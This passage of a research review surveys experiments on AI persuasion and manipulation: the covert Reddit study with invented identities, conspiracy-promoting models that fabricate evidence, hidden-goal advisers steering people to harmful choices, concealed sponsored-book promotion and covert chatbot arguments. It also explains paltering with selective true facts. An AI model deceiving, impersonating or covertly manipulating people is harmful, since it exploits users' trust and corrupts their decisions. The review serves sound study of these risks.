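After the experiment became public, the moderators released an archive of the AI comments with Reddit's permission. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label the persuasive tactics in 1,532 of these comments, which had a median length of 226 words.

| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| A reference to someone's social identity | 46.1% |
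| A first-person claim to an identity | 42.9% |
| Either of these | 67.2% |
| An appeal to an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| An appeal to the writer's own experience | 64.7% |
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Agreement or concession | 72.6% |

The 67% includes comments that merely mention a group, such as teenagers or American tourists, so the 42.9% is closer to a measure of impersonation. One account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, and others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes an account that argued about gender and claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

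If the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments relied on made-up personal experiences, which are harder for a poster to check than a claim about a law. Much of what the experiment measured was therefore manipulation rather than persuasion, and its results can't show how well the same models would have done with honest comments.

The invented identities probably weren't limited to the personalized condition, although The Decoder suggests they belonged to it. If about a third of the comments were personalized, that would be around 510, but 657 comments claimed an identity. Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't check this directly because the archive doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment.

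They also report that almost all the AI comments contained claims to authority, whereas earlier research found none in most human counterarguments on the forum. The human figures come from other samples of the forum, so differences in topic may explain part of the contrast. It would be better to compare the AI comments with human comments in the same discussions, which Jaidka and Ahmed call a priority for future work.

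Their labels for cognitive biases are less convincing. They looked for arguments that relied on eight mental shortcuts. The most frequent was the availability heuristic, judging how common something is from one vivid case, which appeared in 43.8% of comments. Human annotators mostly agreed with the model's labels, but the researchers had revised their instructions using the same examples, so they treat the measured accuracy as an upper limit. They also call confirmation bias especially prevalent, although it ranks fifth in their own counts, at 24.4%. Because the analysis doesn't connect tactics to deltas, it doesn't show which tactics worked.

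### OpenAI's offline test

OpenAI had already used r/ChangeMyView to test its models without posting anything there. According to its *o1 system card* (2024), the company collected old posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

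GPT-4o and the o1 models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that this later model scored in the same range, and it defines "clear superhuman performance" as scoring well above the 95th percentile. Since then, Hackenburg and colleagues have found that newer models are more persuasive than expert humans in conversation.

These percentiles measure something different from the Zurich results, which look higher. OpenAI's figure is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. The Zurich figure is the share of human users whose delta rate was below the AI's average. A model could reach the 99th percentile on the Zurich measure and still lose many individual comparisons. OpenAI also used human replies that had been persuasive, which is a harder standard than all direct replies.

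Evaluators in the offline test don't necessarily hold the opinion being challenged, so they can recognise a good argument without being persuaded by it. A delta, by contrast, comes from the person whose mind the comment was meant to change. The Zurich researchers were right that an offline test leaves open whether a comment would change that person's mind, but they could have studied this with volunteers who posted their real opinions and agreed beforehand that some replies might come from AI.

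### Disclosure and aftermath

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand and told the researchers that the study was exceptionally challenging. Its non-binding advice was to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content. They later apologised, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

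The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April in an announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They objected to the deception, the profiling and the false identities, which included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They also said that the ethics committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

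Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but its ethics committee considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators asked the researchers not to publish, and the researchers at first refused but later decided not to.

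Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research without consent can be acceptable only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. She said researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission. She thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it.

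### What the abstract can support

The comparisons between the three AI conditions are the most trustworthy results because they rest on random assignment, but they are too imprecise to settle much about personalization. There is reasonably good evidence that AI comments won deltas more often than ordinary human comments. Across the plausible ways of counting, they did so two to seven times as often, though some of that lead may come from picking the best of 16 drafts and from inventing life stories. The abstract's conclusion that the models surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness" is unsupported, because the abstract compares them only with other users of one forum.

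Outsiders can't recalculate the rates for each condition without the researchers' data. But they could count the deltas that the released comments received and compare them with those of human replies of similar length in the same discussions. This would test the AI's lead without deceiving anyone else.

The experiment showed that AI comments can win concessions from people who don't know they are in a study. But when Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views over eight weeks of ordinary use, their attitudes hardly changed. One plausible reason for the difference is that the Reddit posters had asked strangers to try to change their minds, though the studies also differed in many other ways, including their topics and how they measured success.

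## False claims and manipulation

The Reddit experiment involved invented identities, and the UK experiments found a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. But neither is a strong test of whether a persuader that is free to lie can change people's minds more than one that must tell the truth.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026, revised July 2026) comes closer to testing this. It reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always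 promoting a falsehood.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence.

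In the table, a positive effect means belief moved in the direction the model was instructed to argue. A claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Effect when promoting the theory (points) | Effect when debunking it (points) | Conversations in which the model tried to promote the theory | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
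| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 21% | 3.6% |

When the models were allowed to lie, true claims had no consistent advantage over false ones. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok were somewhat better at promoting them, and Gemini was somewhat better at debunking them.

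Debunking produced very large changes more often than promoting did. In the first experiment, 16% of people who talked with a debunking model moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who talked with a promoting one. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. But the response scale could explain some of the difference, because the average participant started at 55, and anyone who started above 60 had no room to rise by 40 points.

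These results seem to conflict with the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at correcting wrong answers than at overturning right ones. One likely reason is that many quiz takers knew the right answer, while the conspiracy experiments excluded everyone with a firm view. If so, knowing the subject protects people against false arguments, and specialists would be harder to mislead than the unsure people in the conspiracy experiments.

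### What lying adds

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its effect when promoting a theory from 11.9 to 4.6 points, for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to present accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did try, its effect was only 64% as large as when it was free to lie. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to promote the theory, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that slightly more than half of it came from weaker persuasion when the model did try.

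The same instruction hardly affected debunking, which lowered belief by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that the instruction simply made the model argue less forcefully. Lying apparently helps mainly when the conclusion is false, so it lets a persuader argue effectively for more conclusions. There is little sign that it raises the largest effect a persuader can achieve.

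Making more false claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive either. Claude had the largest effect when promoting theories, although the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Gemini and Grok. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the GPT-4o results were similar. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, almost the same as the average.

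A model can mislead with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which researchers call paltering. To get a regulator to approve a dangerous drug, for example, an AI system could cite three real trials with good results and omit the two that went badly. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find nothing wrong, but this counts as manipulation because it deceives the regulator.

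When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. This shows that a developer can make a capable model that mostly won't follow such instructions. But the other three models, available at the same time, nearly always complied. Someone who wants to spread falsehoods can choose among models, so one careful developer offers limited protection.

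### Corrections and public posts

After the conversation, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked with a second model, which went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points below that level.

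The correction was made under very favourable conditions. It came straight away, from a second model that had the full conversation and the first model's instructions. A minister who had talked privately with a manipulative system would probably get no such help, because nobody else would know what the system had told her. The experiments show that the new beliefs could easily be corrected with this help, but not that ordinary fact-checking would have removed them.

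Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After conversations that debunked the theory, the share of people who would publicly post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After conversations that promoted the theory, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but all three increases could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

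People may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study used imaginary posts, since getting people to spread conspiracy theories would have been unethical. A regulator's decision is more like a public post than a private rating, because she has to put her name to it. If the result carries over to official decisions, effects on private belief will overstate how often a false argument leads to an official act.

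People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Education made people slightly more resistant, and political views made no reliable difference.

The experiments gave mixed results on whether people like a model that misleads them. In the first two, participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's. In the pooled data from all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking model got better ratings.

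### Assistants with a hidden goal

The participants in those experiments were discussing a belief. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied people asking for advice, a more natural setting for manipulation because they expect help. The 233 participants imagined themselves in three situations, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included a product that didn't exist and one with hidden subscription costs.

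Participants rated the options, talked with a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three assistants:

- a neutral assistant that tried to help the user
- an assistant with a hidden goal, which earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one
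- an assistant with the same hidden goal and a list of psychological manipulation tactics

In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-goal assistant, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The rates were no higher when the hidden-goal assistant also had the list of tactics (59.6% and 41.5%). The list may have made the hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people who talked with the assistant that had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% for the assistant that had only the goal. Most people still found both assistants helpful.

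Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money than about emotions, perhaps because they see AI as objective about numbers. The evidence for this is weak, because people chose harmful options more often in the financial situations than in the emotional ones with every assistant, including the neutral one. The hidden goal increased harmful switches by nearly the same amount in both, about 33 percentage points in the financial situations and 30 in the emotional ones. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (62.3% and 35.8%), which make the increase smaller for money than for emotions.

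Fabrication seems to have played a small part. The assistant with the list of tactics fabricated information in 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones, and relied much more on appeals to pleasure. Lying was hardly necessary, because participants knew the products only from a short description. They also had no money at stake and were acting out someone else's problem, so they had less reason to be careful than a real buyer. The study is good evidence that an assistant can exploit the trust of people who ask it for advice on an unfamiliar choice, but weaker evidence that it could do the same to a minister choosing between policies she knows well.

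### How often a model tries and how often it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports much larger experiments, in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read static cards that favoured one side. A second talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. A third talked with a model that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

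The researchers measured two things separately. The first was how often the model tried to manipulate people. Another language model searched each reply about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on other groups. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. These counts are rough, because the searching model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

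The second was how often the attempts worked. The table shows the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the side the cards or the model favoured, calculated from the counts and odds ratios in the paper.

| Topic | Static cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
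| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but the share of people who changed their minds rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The result for investments was similar. The model had most of its advantage over the cards even without those instructions, so the advantage probably came from the conversation and the arguments.

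Health was the exception. The instructions to manipulate added about 14 points there, though the manipulation itself may not be the reason. Without the instructions, the model did unusually badly on health, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers suspect that safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given. Participants rated the model with the instructions as more knowledgeable and helpful, so the instructions may have worked partly by making it a better conversation partner.

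Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. But a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, so these correlations don't show whether the tactics caused the differences.

In the investment task, talking to either version of the model also made people more likely to stake part of a small bonus on their chosen strategy. About 60% did so, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. On public policy, talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no clear effect on donations.

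Counting manipulative replies in pre-release tests is a poor way to predict how many people a model will mislead. A model that uses few of the listed tactics can still change many minds, especially if it misleads people with true statements.

### Why Google tracks manipulation and OpenAI stopped

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google included manipulation out of concern that someone could misuse such a model to cause large-scale harm.

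Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security against theft for models that reach it, because it expects that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. The definition gives no number for "substantially", so experimental results don't directly show whether a model has reached the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did change beliefs in the tests above, but the participants risked at most a few pounds, which is far from severe harm. The framework also allows Google to release a model above the threshold if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so a public release doesn't show that a model is below it.

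OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its framework, from late 2023, tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas and leaves out persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked.

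OpenAI also said that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and that the company builds in safeguards to support this, according to an explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz strongly objected to dropping persuasion from the framework, as he had liked its inclusion in the first version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader question for society and regulators.

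The last of the five criteria is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Google's framework also treats manipulation as a slow harm, but Google concluded that it needs less security, while OpenAI stopped tracking it. The argument that the harm is slow applies better to public opinion than to key decision-makers. If a general orders an attack because a system has deceived him, the harm is immediate, and correcting his beliefs the next day won't undo it. A ban on political manipulation also mainly restricts what customers do with a model, and does less to prevent a model from manipulating people to pursue its own goal.

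### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge whether a model's overall influence on people's opinions is good or bad, which counting tactics and checking claims don't show. It compares the model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, which most people accept as legitimate. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the same questions again. The change in their answers shows roughly what the public would think if it had time to consider the issue.

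Suppose deliberation makes people support a carbon tax more and a benefit cut less. If conversations with a model shift their views in the same directions, that is some evidence that people are responding to good reasons. If the model shifts their views in the opposite directions, researchers should find out why. They can make this comparison without first agreeing on which policies are right.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade. A control group talked with them about travel. Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar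 effects.

Deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, whereas conversations with the models left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than a neighbour with opposing views would, but didn't test this.

The method can miss manipulation. A model could score well by inventing facts that push people in the same direction as a deliberative poll. It could also score badly for a good reason, such as telling people about important evidence that the briefing material left out. The results cover only models without a hidden goal, so they are reassuring about ordinary use but not about models told to deceive. To detect deception, a tester would also have to check the model's claims and what it leaves out. The method works only for questions that a deliberative poll has already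 covered, which rules out most decisions regulators face.

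## From survey answers to behaviour in ordinary life

Most of the experiments so far measured survey answers from participants who had agreed to pay attention. To have an effect in ordinary life, an AI system has to reach people who haven't agreed to that, and then get them to act. In 2026, researchers and election campaigns produced evidence on both steps. AI was good at getting people to act once they were in a conversation, but getting them to start one was much harder.

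### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A frontier model then talked with the participant for seven minutes on average, trying to persuade them to sign. A control group talked with a model about something non-political.

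To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also led participants to give the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus, and made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it instead of switching to another charity. The evidence on effort was weaker. Participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise more money, and the conversations added 2.3 clicks, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

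Opinions moved less than readers might infer from these numbers. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 25.

The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to give a lot of information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the information prompt was again among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for signing, at 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised signing most, at 23.7 points. Prompts to help people form a concrete plan (21.2) and to ask for small commitments before larger ones (20.6) came next.

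Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight prompts in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These correlations compare methods rather than individual people, so they don't show that anyone signed a petition they disagreed with. A rough calculation also gives wide 95% intervals, about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

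The results for the information prompt are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. How much participants said they had learned supports the same conclusion, since it correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87 in the first experiment) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15).

Most findings on what makes AI persuasive may not carry over to behaviour. Claim density, for example, seems to explain much of the difference in persuasiveness between prompts, and between AI and human debaters, but those studies measured opinions. A model that makes twice as many claims may change more minds without getting more people to act. The evidence for AI's advantage over humans doesn't come only from opinions, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude also raised more money than professional canvassers.

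In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. Someone who wants a drug approved might therefore gain more by using AI to hurry a regulator who already leans towards approval than by trying to convert one who opposes it. The regulator's beliefs would hardly change, so an experiment that measured only beliefs would miss the effect.

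However, signing a petition is easy, and signers don't have to defend their choice to colleagues. The participants were also paid to talk with the model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage with it, rather than finding the right technique.

### An AI bookseller

Shoppers who ask an AI for advice have already engaged with it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and someone who chose at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

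Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five frontier models. The table shows how often they chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could later identify the books the system had promoted. Accuracy is the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, where anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
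|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because only the instruction to persuade differs. That instruction raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. If the promotion deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it persuaded about 47% of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one. That persuasion rate is much higher than any in the political experiments.

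The label and warning made no statistically significant difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Hiding the chatbot's intent significantly reduced its advantage over neutral descriptions, to about 40% of the advantage that open promotion had, presumably because the chatbot had to be less pushy to avoid suspicion. A hidden persuader seems to face a trade-off between going unnoticed and having a large effect.

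Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the conditions. The chatbots changed which book people chose, but didn't make them value it more than the book they would have picked from a search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, equivalent to about one in seven of those who had kept it. Most of them therefore still kept the book after learning that the chatbot had steered their choice.

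This task was easy for the AI because the readers had come to choose a book, many probably had no strong preference between titles they hadn't read, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. The experiment shows how much an adviser can influence the decisions of people who seek its help with an open mind, but it provides little evidence about how to influence people who haven't asked for advice.

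### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller set out a useful way to think about this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and paying attention, and can then accept or reject it. The average effect on everyone a campaign targets is roughly

effect on the target group = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

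Survey experiments measure the second factor and set the first close to 1. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* combines the two to estimate how much a campaign would have to spend to gain one supporter, dividing the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person. The estimate covers a single policy, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants.

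Chen, Kalla and their colleagues found that a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a human advocate each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points roughly a month later. They used the 5-point figure, and to find out what a conversation would cost, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per supporter gained |
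|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey panel Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The researchers spent $199.74 on the first Meta campaign and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the model added about 5 cents to each. If every hundred conversations gain 5 supporters, each supporter costs about $74 ($3.68 / 0.05).

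The assumed effects explain why the video looks more expensive. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, where viewers pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the estimate uses the lowest answer, 1%, and doesn't discount the chatbot's effect at all. At 14%, the video would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per supporter, roughly a tenth of the price of the first chatbot campaign. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and they noticed that people on Prolific were more willing to engage with it than people from Meta. There is therefore only weak support for the claim that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising, which Simon repeats when he calls persuasion "dirt cheap" in theory.

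The estimates of scale depend less on that choice. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters, fewer than one per 2,000 people shown it. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so persuading people there would gain at most about 5,500 supporters.

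Newer models are more persuasive than the one in this estimate. If the lasting effect doubled, the cost per supporter would halve. But a better model can't persuade people who never start the conversation, so it would still reach only about 1% of those who saw the advertisement.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

An AI company could reach people through the chatbot they already use, without buying advertisements. The leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company, or someone who had tampered with its model, could slip political arguments into ordinary answers.

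Kalla tested this in a preregistered field experiment, published in November 2026. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, over eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

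Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the smaller effect would be at most about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect of hidden persuasion could therefore be zero, but is unlikely to be more than about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

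The experiment is the best available evidence on persuasion in ordinary chatbot use, because participants used the chatbot for their own purposes and were assigned to groups at random. The open conversation shows that attitudes in the same study could move, so the weak result isn't due to unusually stubborn participants or an unusually difficult policy.

The reason for this result is unclear, but openings for a hidden argument may have been rare. Most people probably don't ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy very often, and some participants may never have done so. If a hidden argument worked as well as an open conversation, an average effect of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of participants received one.

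Hidden arguments may also be weaker. They have to fit into an answer to some other question, and the chatbot can't keep arguing the point without revealing that it is trying to persuade. In the bookselling experiment, concealment removed about 60% of the effect. If concealment removed the same share here, an average of 0.034 would mean that about a quarter of participants had received a full-strength hidden argument.

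A third explanation is that participants had little exposure overall. Even over eight weeks, someone who asked about the policy twice may have read less about it than people do in one open conversation lasting several minutes. This could matter a lot, because the effect of a conversation seems to depend heavily on how much argument it contains.

The effect of the hidden arguments may also have faded over time. The open conversation came at the end, when some of the hidden arguments would have been weeks old. In the UK experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the hidden arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks and faded at that rate, a little under half of their effect would have remained on average. Fading alone can't explain a tenfold difference, but it could have combined with the other causes. Fading and weaker arguments together could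 account for the result even if half of the participants had received a hidden argument.

The open conversation might also seem more persuasive than it was, because participants could tell which answer it was meant to produce. People who didn't notice the hidden arguments didn't have that cue.

Comparing the two chatbot groups, but including only people who raised the policy themselves, could separate some of these explanations. Nobody had argued with these people about the policy before they first raised it, so the comparison would show how well hidden arguments worked on those who received them. A tiny effect would mean that hidden arguments are weak, while a large one would mean that the main limit was how rarely the topic came up.

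The reason for Kalla's result matters for key decision-makers. A finance minister who used an AI assistant to work on economic policy would raise the topic every day. If the result arose because the topic rarely came up, it offers little reassurance about her. It is much more reassuring if hidden arguments are weak even when the topic does come up.

Kalla concludes more narrowly that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for the public as a whole.

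### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can't force people into conversations either, but they can invite them, and a growing number did so by text message in the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI systems that are given campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some campaigns used them mainly to record what voters cared about, others to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

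Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist interviewed in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), says a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and AI takes over if the voter answers. Only voters who answer can therefore have a persuasive conversation with the AI.

Few voters reply to political texts from AI assistants. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tadepalli, citing CBS News, gives a reply rate of 1.7% for one midterm campaign.

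Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, gave Javaid a much higher response rate of 5–10%. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every hundred texts. Both statements can be true if each voter received between 4 and 12 texts. The higher rate may then be the share of people who eventually respond to repeated messages, rather than the share who answer any one of them. The 5–10% figure comes from a company that sells the service, so some caution is sensible.

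Suppose an AI system moves the people it talks with by 10 points on a 0–100 scale, as the best models do in surveys, and 1.7% of the voters it targets reply. Then

effect on all targeted voters = 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points

Making the AI 50% more persuasive would raise the average effect from 0.17 to about 0.26 points, while doubling the reply rate would raise it to 0.34. Even 0.17 may be too high, since Tadepalli reports that only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If shorter conversations had no effect, the average would fall to between 0.02 and 0.03 points. This assumption is pessimistic, because the survey conversations took well under an hour.

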